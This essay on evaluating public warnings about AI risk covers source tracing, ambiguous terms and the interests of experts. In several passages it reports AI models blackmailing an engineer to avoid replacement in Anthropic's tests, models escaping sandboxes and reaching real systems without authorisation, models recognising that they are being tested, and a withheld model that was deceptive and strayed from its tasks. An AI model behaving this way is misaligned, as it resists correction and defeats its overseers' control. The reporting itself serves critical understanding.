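In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk at Harvard. He then answered objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction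 or something comparably bad, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

That jump was smaller than it looks. Respondents chose among seven ranges, and the median moved up by one range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. The respondents had also chosen to attend an evening event about a book with that title, and their median beforehand was already 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The study had no comparison group, and one of its two authors was the speaker.

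Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it, but these numbers are too small to read much into. The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates. An hour with a good speaker can thus leave a beginner more worried and more certain, without time to explore the layers of reply and counter-reply that Timothy Gowers found so hard to get through. A persuasive sceptic might well have the same effect in the other direction.

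The two studies are compatible. Trippenbach and colleagues tested short messages on a broad sample of the public, and Soares had an hour with people who were already interested.

### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Some critics think spreading alarm about extinction is itself harmful. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords similarly called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

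*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does now. The first premise is that such talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second premise is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from present harm.

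Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. Their replies to the four claimed effects vary in strength.

- **Investment.** Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was growing. They think the success of ChatGPT explains both. That is plausible, but they don't rule out that the talk added something.
- **Executives.** Technology executives were prominent before anyone discussed extinction, and industries such as tobacco have usually played risks down. This explains why executives have influence, but not whether extinction talk gives them more.
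- **Company messaging.** Google took an image generator offline in February 2024 because of inaccurate and biased pictures, so companies do respond publicly to present harms. One incident can't show what they usually talk about.
- **Legislation.** California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems, and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. This is their best evidence, though it dates from 2024, and politicians have paid far more attention to extinction since September 2026.

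They dispute the second premise, arguing that attention is not a fixed quantity and that worry about a large risk can draw attention to smaller ones. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. One author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. His affiliation is a reason for caution about their verdict, and there is similar reason for caution about some critics of extinction talk, who work on present harms and want others to fund that work.

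*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides direct evidence about individuals from three preregistered online experiments run in 2024. Two had 3,000 and 4,800 American participants, and the third had 3,000 people split between the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. A control group read none.

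The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than extinction whatever they had read. The only sign of a reduction came in the second experiment, where people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

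So reading a few alarming headlines doesn't seem to crowd out other worries, at least straight away, though months of them might. More importantly, the experiments don't measure effects on government spending or laws. A ministry with ten AI specialists can't assign all ten to two problems at once, even though a reader can worry about both. Researchers would have to compare budgets, staff time and bills before and after a surge of alarm to find out whether it distracts governments.

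### Three resignations

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Jacob Coxon's September 2026 warning with two earlier resignation posts by AI safety researchers.

| Who resigned | When | Words from the post | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, from OpenAI | May 2024 | "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
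| Mrinank Sharma, from Anthropic | February 2026 | "the world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, from Anthropic | September 2026 | "gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million within days |

Coxon's post got about 16 times as many views as Leike's and perhaps 100 times as many as Sharma's, though the counts cover different periods and one person can view a post several times. The messages also differ more than Lichtenberg suggests when he calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, because Leike's quoted complaint is about a company's priorities and Coxon's is about everyone's survival.

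Wording can't explain much of this difference. If views rise in proportion to retweets and each moral-emotional word adds 12% to retweets, Coxon would have needed about 25 more such words than Leike to get 16 times the views.

Lichtenberg points to support from colleagues. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic backed Coxon publicly, and Joe Benton, a safety researcher there, called the account "broadly accurate". Endorsements from people still at the company probably made the story harder to dismiss and gave journalists something new to report. But the colleagues were responding to a post that was already circulating, so its reach may partly explain their support.

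The political explanation has the same problem. Within about two days of the post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty. These reactions could have kept the story going, but they can't have started it. Events before the post seem the most likely explanation, although three posts are too few to test it. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a test environment. Coxon's post followed what the amplification framework calls a signal event, whereas Sharma wrote before it, having resigned five months before the letter.

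A sudden burst of coverage can also make people suspect that someone coordinated the press. Coordination would leave evidence, such as interviews arranged before the post appeared or advance copies sent to journalists, and anyone who alleges it should produce that evidence. Advance briefing would help explain how widely the warning spread, but it wouldn't show that the warning was false, since universities and charities also brief reporters before they publish. Luck and the platform's ranking of posts may also have contributed, though outsiders can rarely measure either.

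### Sharing is not believing

Lichtenberg wrote of the response to Coxon that "the wisdom of crowds is speaking loudly". Crowds can be wise when many people judge a question independently and their errors cancel out. But people who repost a warning are all responding to the same warning, and most haven't checked it, so a million reposts may add no information to the original.

People also share things for reasons other than belief, and someone who is convinced may share nothing. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* describes a model in which people share moral and emotional posts partly to show which group they belong to, and the platform's design rewards them for it. Others share a post to mock it or to ask whether it is true, and the view count includes them all.

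Wide reach is therefore poor evidence that a claim is true. *Manufacturing Pessimism* reports that novel or false content spreads faster and further than true content. If so, wide reach could even count slightly against a claim. A warning that fewer people see, such as Sharma's, is no less likely to be true for that reason. Popularity is also poor evidence for a post that mocks the warnings.

A reader can use this distinction before sharing a warning. Readers can share a warning they don't believe to ask what others know about it, but recipients can't tell that unless the reader says so, and a note such as "I haven't checked this" is enough.

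## Restating a claim and tracing it to its source

Anyone who wants to check a warning should first write down what it claims, in one sentence. Two people who have read the same headline often disagree about this, and may not notice until they try to put it into words. The sentence should have five parts:

1. a subject, meaning a named model, company or group rather than just "AI"
2. an event that a stranger would recognise if it happened
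3. a date
4. a condition, such as "if companies carry on as they are" or "in a test without safeguards"
5. the speaker's degree of confidence.

If the speaker left a part out, the reader can write "not given" instead of guessing, and then note what would count against the claim. "AI will soon escape our control" has no clear date, condition or degree of confidence, and people could argue for years about whether it had happened. The claim may still be true, but nobody can check it until somebody supplies the missing parts.

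### One prediction, several verdicts

In March 2025 Dario Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that within "three to six months" AI would be writing 90 percent of the code. He added that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. The first prediction has an event and a deadline, September 2025, and he sounded fairly sure of it. But he didn't specify whose code he meant or what counts as writing it.

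| What "90 percent of the code" might mean | Verdict for September 2025 |
|---|---|
| All new code in the world | Almost certainly wrong |
| All the code that Anthropic accepts into its own software | Doubtful |
| The code of some teams or companies | Probably right, but hard to get wrong |
| Programmers have almost nothing left to do | Amodei did not predict this |

In October 2025 Amodei said that the prediction had come true within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with, which is a narrower claim than the one he had made to the think tank. Even the narrower claim is uncertain. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026. The actual figure could be above 90%, but Anthropic would probably have said so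 if it were. Amodei may also have meant all code written, and programmers discard a lot of code before anyone merges it.

If Anthropic was reporting 80% eight months after the deadline, the world was surely below 90% at the deadline. The fourth reading fails because Amodei said in the same talk that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and how to design it.

It is best to choose the reading the original audience would most naturally have understood, and to do so before looking up the result. People at a foreign-policy think tank would probably have taken "the code" to mean code in general, so on that reading the prediction was wrong. But someone who stopped there would miss how far AI programming had come at one company only fourteen months after the talk.

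### Words with two meanings

Some words make a claim hard to restate because specialists and the public use them differently. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, call a word's ordinary flexibility "innocent polysemy". Polysemy becomes strategic when a speaker benefits from two meanings at once, either because different listeners hear different things or because the speaker can deny one meaning later. The paper also coins "glosslighting" for using a technical term that suggests a familiar, often human, quality and then retreating to the narrow definition when challenged. The speaker need not intend to deceive, as long as the misunderstanding is foreseeable.

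"Reasoning" is one of their examples. Jason Wei and colleagues showed that language models solve problems better if they first write out intermediate steps. They left open whether the models are "actually 'reasoning'", but their paper's title states that the method "elicits reasoning". The claim that a model reasons can mean, narrowly, that it writes out steps and gets more answers right, which a test can confirm. In the everyday sense, the claim suggests that the model understands the problem, which a higher score doesn't establish.

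The same method works for words that LaCroix and colleagues don't discuss, such as "escape". In computer security, a program escapes when it gets out of a sandbox, a closed environment for running it safely. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) used "sandbox escape" in this sense for behaviour that Anthropic and Meta had reported from internal tests. In everyday English, an escaped prisoner is at large, but a program that escapes its sandbox may still be running on its developer's computers, where staff can switch it off. A reader can find out which kind of escape a headline means by asking what the program got past, what it reached, and whether anyone could still stop it. What models reached in the summer of 2026 was serious. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had gained unauthorised access to "real computer systems".

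"Artificial general intelligence" causes a different problem, because even specialists define it in several ways. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, not at every intellectual task. A machine could meet that definition while failing at unpaid tasks, so "AGI by 2028" might be true under OpenAI's definition but false under others. LaCroix and colleagues mention a survey of more than 70 definitions of intelligence alone.

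"Could" is the hardest of these words to pin down. "AI could destroy humanity" may mean that it is physically possible, that current systems are able to do it, or that the speaker thinks it fairly likely. Almost everyone can accept the first meaning, and almost no evidence would count against it. Sceptics use the word too, as in "AI progress could stall next year". In both cases the listener should ask how likely the speaker thinks the outcome is, and by when.

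LaCroix and colleagues offer literal replacements for many terms, but these can also mislead. They would replace "scheming" with a description of text that a model produces under certain prompts or incentives, conditioned on a goal. When an AI agent breaks into a company, that text includes commands that somebody else's computers carry out. A reader who pictures only words on a screen will underestimate the harm.

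### Lateral reading and SIFT

Once the claim is written down, the next step is to find its source. One way to do this is lateral reading, which means leaving a page to look up its author and claim in other sources before reading it closely. Mike Caulfield, an American digital literacy researcher, turned this and related habits into a four-step method called SIFT.

1. Stop. Before reading on or sharing, ask whether you already know the source and its reputation. A strong emotional reaction is a good reason to pause.
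2. Investigate the source. Open a new tab and search for the author or organisation, not for the claim. A minute is usually enough to learn whether a website belongs to a newspaper, a lobby group or a company with something to sell.
3. Find better coverage. Look for the best available report on the same claim, which may not be the one that reached you. If only obscure sites have a sensational story, that tells you something too.
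4. Trace claims, quotes and media to their original context. Follow the links until you reach the study, speech or document, then compare its wording with your sentence.

The idea came from *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), for which Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew observed 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judging unfamiliar websites. One task compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, with the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that had split from it. Both had respectable-looking sites. All the fact-checkers considered the Academy more reliable, while many of the historians couldn't decide and most of the students chose the College. The historians and students tended to stay on the page and study its design, references and tone, while the fact-checkers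 left almost immediately to see what others said about the organisation.

The sample was small, and fact-checkers do this for a living. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg and colleagues later tested whether schools could teach the skill. Teachers in one urban school district gave six 50-minute lessons, and 499 students, some in those classes and some in matched comparison classes, took tests before and after. The students who had the lessons improved significantly more than the others at judging what they found online. But the researchers matched the classes instead of assigning them at random, and the tests don't show whether students still use the skill on their phones a year later.

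In five experiments, Kevin Aslett and colleagues found that people who searched online about a false news story became about 19% more likely to believe it (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, 2024). The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sites. Pasting a headline into a search engine tends to return other copies of the same story, so it is safer to search for the people and organisations involved, or to add a term such as "denied" or "original report".

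Chatbots can speed up tracing, but the evidence on relying on their verdicts is mixed. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), by Matthew DeVerna and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people saw a chatbot's assessments of political headlines. The chatbot identified most false headlines correctly, but its assessments did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. When it wrongly labelled a true headline false, people believed the headline less. Current models are much better than that 2023 chatbot, but in October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC still found serious sourcing problems in 31% of AI assistants' answers about the news. A sensible use is to ask a chatbot for the earliest source of a claim and then open that source yourself. Opening the source matters more when the claim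 is about the company that made the chatbot.

### The drone that killed its operator

In June 2023 a story spread that a US Air Force drone had attacked the person controlling it. PC Gamer reported in a headline that, in a simulation, the drone had gone rogue and killed its simulated operator for not letting it kill "everything it wanted to". In one widely shared tweet, the word "simulation" appeared only in the attached screenshot. *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023) reports that a video on Instagram added that the drone "had a mind of its own".

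Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) traced the screenshot to the Royal Aeronautical Society's account of a conference it had held in London that May. At the conference, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's head of AI testing, described a drone that scored points for destroying missile sites but needed a human operator's permission to fire. He said the drone killed the operator because the operator's refusals kept it from scoring. He said that when killing the operator was made to lose it points, the drone destroyed the communications tower instead.

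A reader who traced the story to this account would have found it confirmed, because the largest error was in the source itself. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* quotes the society's report at length, including Hamilton's words "We trained the system". On 2 June the society added a correction in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military.

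The original account contained some warning signs. It gave no date for the test and did not describe the simulator. The War Zone also asked how a drone that needed human approval to fire could have fired without it, which a reader without technical training could have asked too. It also asked why the drone's designers would deduct points for attacking their own side instead of blocking such attacks.

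Denials need checking too. An Air Force spokesperson told reporters that Hamilton's remarks were "taken out of context", which is hard to reconcile with his words "We trained the system". The War Zone pointed out that headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Hamilton's base. Some reports of the denial were also third-hand. Al Arabiya's *US Air Force denies reports of AI-controlled drone simulation that 'killed' operator* (2023) relied on The Guardian, which relied on a statement to Insider. Full Fact could not verify every simulation the Air Force may have run, but after Hamilton withdrew the story, no one still claimed that the test had happened.

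Hamilton still thought the outcome "plausible", because a system rewarded only for destroying targets may treat the person who says no as an obstacle. This argument may well be right, but the story provides no evidence for it beyond his opinion.

### The model that tried blackmail

The blackmail story of May 2025 began with a real experiment. Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* opened by saying that an AI model had the ability to blackmail developers and "isn't afraid to use it". Further down, it said that the company and the emails were invented and that the test left the model only two options. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) called the emails fictional but said they were about the model's "creators", and didn't mention the two options.

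Both reports drew on the safety document that Anthropic published with its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The instructions told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails said the replacement was more capable and shared its values. Anthropic had designed the test so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. Given other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

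A month later Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several developers. The researchers blocked honest alternatives to blackmail with emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that the executive's likely successors agreed with him. In one version, the model was also instructed to serve American interests, which the company was abandoning. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96 of 100 runs of that version, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so equally often. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never chose blackmail with the original prompt, but did in 12% of runs after the researchers changed the prompt slightly.

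By 2026 The Jerusalem Post was describing blackmail and similar misconduct in "as many as 96% of tested scenarios". The number is accurate, but in the study a model misbehaved in 96% of runs of one scenario, which was carefully built to elicit misconduct. The newspaper's wording implies that the model misbehaved in nearly every scenario tried. A reader can catch this kind of error by checking what the 96% is a percentage of.

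Some retellings kept more of the context. Fortune (2025), for example, included Anthropic's statement that it had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real situations usually offer more alternatives.

Sceptical accounts can also lose information. Edwards (2025), in *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, called the scenarios "highly contrived" and the behaviour "design flaws dressed up as intentional guile". The scenarios were contrived, but Anthropic had not told the models to blackmail anyone, and none of them did so when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals. Behaviour caused by a design flaw can also still be harmful.

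A careful restatement would be: "In a fictional test in 2025 that left AI models no ethical way to avoid being replaced, models from several companies often chose blackmail without being told to." The test does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. Anthropic said in June 2025 that it knew of no real case, but that statement is now well over a year old, so anyone repeating it should check whether it still holds.

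If a later model passed such a test, that would not settle the matter either, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave well without being trustworthy, as a person who suspects a trap might. Willison (2025) quotes a passage in which Anthropic declined to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often showed that it knew it was in a test.

### When the trail ends at unnamed insiders

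Some claims can't be traced to a document or a named speaker. On 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be safely released. Mills attributed this to more than two dozen sources "familiar with the internal debates", in a passage that Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) reproduced.

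Other sites picked up the story the same day. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) described the worried employees as terrified. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, gave more detail, including that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products or stop training stronger ones. These articles all depend on Axios, so together they count as one report.

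This statement combines two claims, that many employees hold this belief and that the belief is correct. People inside the companies are good witnesses to the first, and two dozen of them make it very likely that the worry is real and not one person's grudge. But someone familiar with a debate may not share the worry, and worried employees are probably keener to talk to a reporter, so "many" could mean a small minority of a staff of thousands. The second claim depends on test results that outsiders haven't seen, and more unnamed sources add little support for it if they all heard about the same tests.

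The next step is to look for on-the-record statements. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic described a model that it had no plans to release, that staff used heavily, and that was noticeably better at many internal tasks. This supports the claim that stronger unreleased models exist. But Anthropic gave a more ordinary reason for holding this one back, saying that it routinely trains exploratory models it never means to sell. It also said the improvement was smaller than an earlier jump that year. OpenAI's position was closer to the insiders' account. It was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities.

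Jacob Coxon put his name to his warning in September, so readers can look up where he worked and hold him to his words if he turns out to be wrong. Unnamed sources can exaggerate with less risk, but they can also reveal things that would get a named employee fired. The reporter usually knows who they are and can check that they work where they say they do. Readers have to rely on the outlet for that, and a report deserves more weight when the outlet explains how many sources it has and how they know what they claim. In its August article on the Astra delay, Axios relied on a single "source familiar" for its claim of a broad shift in thinking at the AI companies, which is much weaker support.

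Until better evidence appears, it is best to record the claim with its source: "Axios reports, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources, that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubt their strongest models can be safely released." A staff survey, or confirmation from employees under their own names, would strengthen the claim about what employees believe. Supporting the claim about the models themselves would require published test results or a report from an outside evaluator with access to the models.

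## Judging the speaker's knowledge and interests

After tracing a claim to a named person, a reader who can't follow the technical argument can still ask what that person is in a position to know and what they would gain if people believed the claim. The answers affect how much weight the claim deserves, but they don't settle whether it is true.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice who hears two experts contradict each other could have good reason to trust one of them more. The American philosopher listed five things to look at:

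1. the arguments that each expert gives
2. how many other experts agree with each
3. how other experts rate them, including through degrees and appointments
4. their interests and biases
5. their past record of being right.

Novices can't check most of the steps in an expert's argument, such as a claim about how training shapes a model's goals, but they can see whether experts respond to each other's points. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never rebuts any in return, Goldman takes this as a sign of greater expertise. The sign is weak for AI because both sides have had years to prepare replies, and a five-minute interview mostly shows who has practised. Goldman himself warned that a quick, smooth answer may come from good coaching.

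Counting the experts on each side works only if they reached their views separately. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's opinion.

AI experts receive plenty of recognition from their peers, but it doesn't measure how well they judge the technology's risks. Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks AI poses a significant risk of extinction, won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, the technology behind today's models. The prize is good evidence that he understands neural networks, but no prize is awarded for judging whether a technology will cause human extinction. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, complains that Hinton's claims about AI and consciousness dismay cognitive scientists. That is a reason not to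 treat the prize as evidence of expertise in other subjects, though Hinton could be wrong about consciousness and right about the danger.

As evidence that interests can bias conclusions, Goldman cited a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This may be partly because companies chose to fund studies of their more promising drugs, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. In AI, nearly every prominent speaker has some interest, so checking for interests seldom gives a reason to trust one side over the other. Goldman also worried about biases that a whole research community shares, for instance if its members habitually exaggerate their findings to attract funding. An outsider can hardly detect a shared bias by comparing one member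 with another.

Goldman thought a specialist's track record might be the novice's best evidence. Only a specialist can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether the specialist was right. Some AI forecasts can be checked this way within months. Readers can't check a prediction of extinction this way, so they have to use the speaker's record on other questions.

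### Anderson's tests, and why AI strains them

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson was more optimistic in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). Using climate change as her example, she argued that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can judge whom to trust. The reader assesses each speaker in three ways, then looks for a consensus among the speakers who pass.

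- **Expertise.** Anderson ranks people on eight levels, from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to researchers who publish regularly in the field and finally its leaders.
- **Honesty.** Warning signs include conflicts of interest, earlier scientific fraud, misleading statistics, and persistently misrepresenting what opponents say.
- **Responsibility.** Speakers lose credit if they avoid peer review, promote crackpot theories, or keep repeating a claim after a public refutation without answering it. Anderson calls this last habit "dialogic irrationality".

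The tests work well for climate change, where researchers publish most of the evidence and a United Nations panel reviews it. Anderson cites a literature survey in which 75% of papers accepted human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it.

The ranking of expertise works poorly for AI because it relies on publications and citations. A professor with hundreds of papers ranks above a company engineer with none, even if only the engineer has seen the latest model's test results. Nearly everyone also fails the rule about peer review. Anderson faults people for taking their ideas to the press before making their case to experts, but Dario Amodei published his September warning as a web essay, and many of his critics replied in magazines. Journals often take longer to review a paper than AI companies take to replace the model it describes. A fairer test is whether speakers let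 outsiders who might disagree with them examine the evidence.

The most reliable of these tests is whether the speaker misrepresents opponents. A reader can apply it without technical knowledge by checking what the opponents wrote. Matt Shumer fails this test when he dismisses everyone who doubts AI's progress, as does a sceptic who claims that everyone who fears AI expects a conscious, malevolent robot.

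Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until the experts reach a consensus. There is no consensus on extinction from AI, so her advice is to have no opinion on it yet. That is reasonable as a rule about belief, but a person or government may have to act before the experts agree. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further, arguing that novices should stop trying to decide which side is right when experts conflict, because the attempt won't reliably leave them with a better justified belief. This may well be right about choosing a side, but novices can still notice that a particular speaker has no relevant knowledge, or has dodged an obvious question, and give that speaker less weight.

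### An expert in what?

One warning usually draws on several fields, and few people know more than one or two of them well.

| Question | Who is likely to know most |
|---|---|
| How quickly are models improving? | Researchers who build or test the newest ones |
| Could AI agents take over many computers at once? | Security specialists, especially those who defend large networks |
| When will a given ability arrive? | Forecasters with good records on similar questions |
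| Could an attack by AI kill everyone? | Specialists in disease, weapons and food supply, each for one route |
| Would people respond in time? | Emergency planners, historians, political scientists |

Someone who builds models has inside knowledge for the first row but no special authority on the last. The Hugging Face break-in shows how much the choice of expert matters. Amodei took it as a sign of worse to come, while Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Ball quotes, stressed that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Mitchell was explaining how the break-in happened, whereas Amodei was concerned with what might happen next. Someone can know how to secure a test without knowing how fast agents will improve.

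Optimists also make claims outside their fields. Demis Hassabis has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease within about a decade. According to Ball, drug developers seem unconvinced.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate and that journalists too readily assume the people who make the technology know best. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about how "expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", and concludes that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. Ball is right that building a model doesn't qualify anyone to estimate the chance of extinction. But he goes too far if he means that readers should trust insiders less on everything, because insiders are still the best witnesses to what happens in their own laboratories.

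Self-selection also skews the opinions of both insiders and critics. A person who expects AI to amount to little probably won't take a job at a frontier lab, and a person who thinks it harmless won't join a safety organisation. A survey of staff at either kind of organisation would find widespread belief in powerful AI even if nobody had changed their mind since being hired.

### Who gains from alarm, and who from reassurance

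| Speaker | Possible gain from alarm | Possible gain from reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs selling shares | Products look powerful; the company looks responsible | Calmer customers and investors; fewer restrictions |
| Safety organisations and their funders | Donations, influence, book sales | Usually little, unless they hold shares in AI companies |
| Chipmakers such as Nvidia | Little | Continued sales of chips for training models |
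| Competitors | Time to catch up if the leaders pause | No licensing rules that would favour the leaders |
| Critics with an audience | Little from alarm about extinction | Readers, book sales, funding for work on present harms |

Anthropic submitted a draft of its share offering to the US regulator in June 2026, three months before the September warnings. On 18 November it priced the shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026), which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

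The interests of companies and campaigners can also overlap. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021 and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023. Employees of AI companies often own shares, which could lose value if governments imposed the slowdown that some employees want. People on both sides of the debate also have books to sell. Nate Soares has one about extinction, and Michael Serazio, a communication professor, mentions his own book about authenticity while arguing that such warnings are a sales pitch.

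Almost every speaker has a stake in the subject, so rejecting everyone who does would leave a reader with few sources. It makes more sense to give less weight to statements that serve the speaker's interest and extra weight to those that go against it. For example, a safety warning from Nvidia would deserve more weight than its assurances about safety.

### Do companies warn in order to sell?

The suspicion that warnings about AI serve the industry's interests predates this year's warnings. In May 2023 more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dylan Baker, an engineer at a research institute concerned with AI's present harms, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" (PopSci, *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*). Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us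 all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that AI companies must persuade investors that the enormous sums they have put in are worth it, and that warning of a technology powerful enough to end civilisation also suggests it can handle routine office work.

Serazio adds that the warnings are part of the sell "intentional or not", a phrase that covers two claims. The first is that executives warn because it helps them sell. The second is that warnings help sales whatever the speaker intends, which could be true even if every speaker were terrified.

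There are two main alternative explanations to the claim about motive. Companies might want regulation that suits them, or the people giving the warnings might simply be afraid. We would expect to see something different under each explanation.

| | To sell | To get favourable rules | Sincere fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who warns | Mostly people with a product or shares to sell | Mostly established companies | Also people who gain nothing or lose by it |
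| Which laws they support | None that bind them | Laws that burden rivals more | Laws that bind them too |
| What they do with a risky model | Release it, perhaps after a publicised delay | Release it once it meets the rules | Hold it back even at a loss |

The record suggests that people who warn about AI risk are sincere. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher with no AI to sell, published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman said that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. A wish to sell AI can't explain where the fear came from, though it might explain why some companies repeat it so often.

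The companies have lobbied differently on AI laws. OpenAI lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI law and opposed the California bill on catastrophic risk that the governor vetoed in 2024. This fits the sales explanation better than sincere fear, although someone who sincerely fears AI may still oppose a badly drafted law. Anthropic said the amended California bill would probably do more good than harm, and in 2025 it endorsed a lighter California law that makes large developers publish their safety plans. Anthropic already published such plans, so the law required little change from it, and all three explanations can account for the endorsement.

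In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote passable English, but withheld the full version, saying that people might misuse it, for example to produce fake news. The announcement brought OpenAI much publicity. The company had no commercial product at the time, but it was about to seek outside investors. It released the full model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. People often cite the episode to show that AI companies raise false alarms, but the warning was about misuse rather than extinction, and a cautious company would have withheld and then released the model just as a publicity-seeking one would.

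### What a costly action is worth

Companies can easily say things they don't mean, so it makes sense to look at what they give up. A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity to the extent that an insincere company would not have made it.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble sticking to authorised tasks. Giving up a release sets a company back in a race, but customers don't want an agent that deceives them, so ordinary quality control would also explain the decision. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

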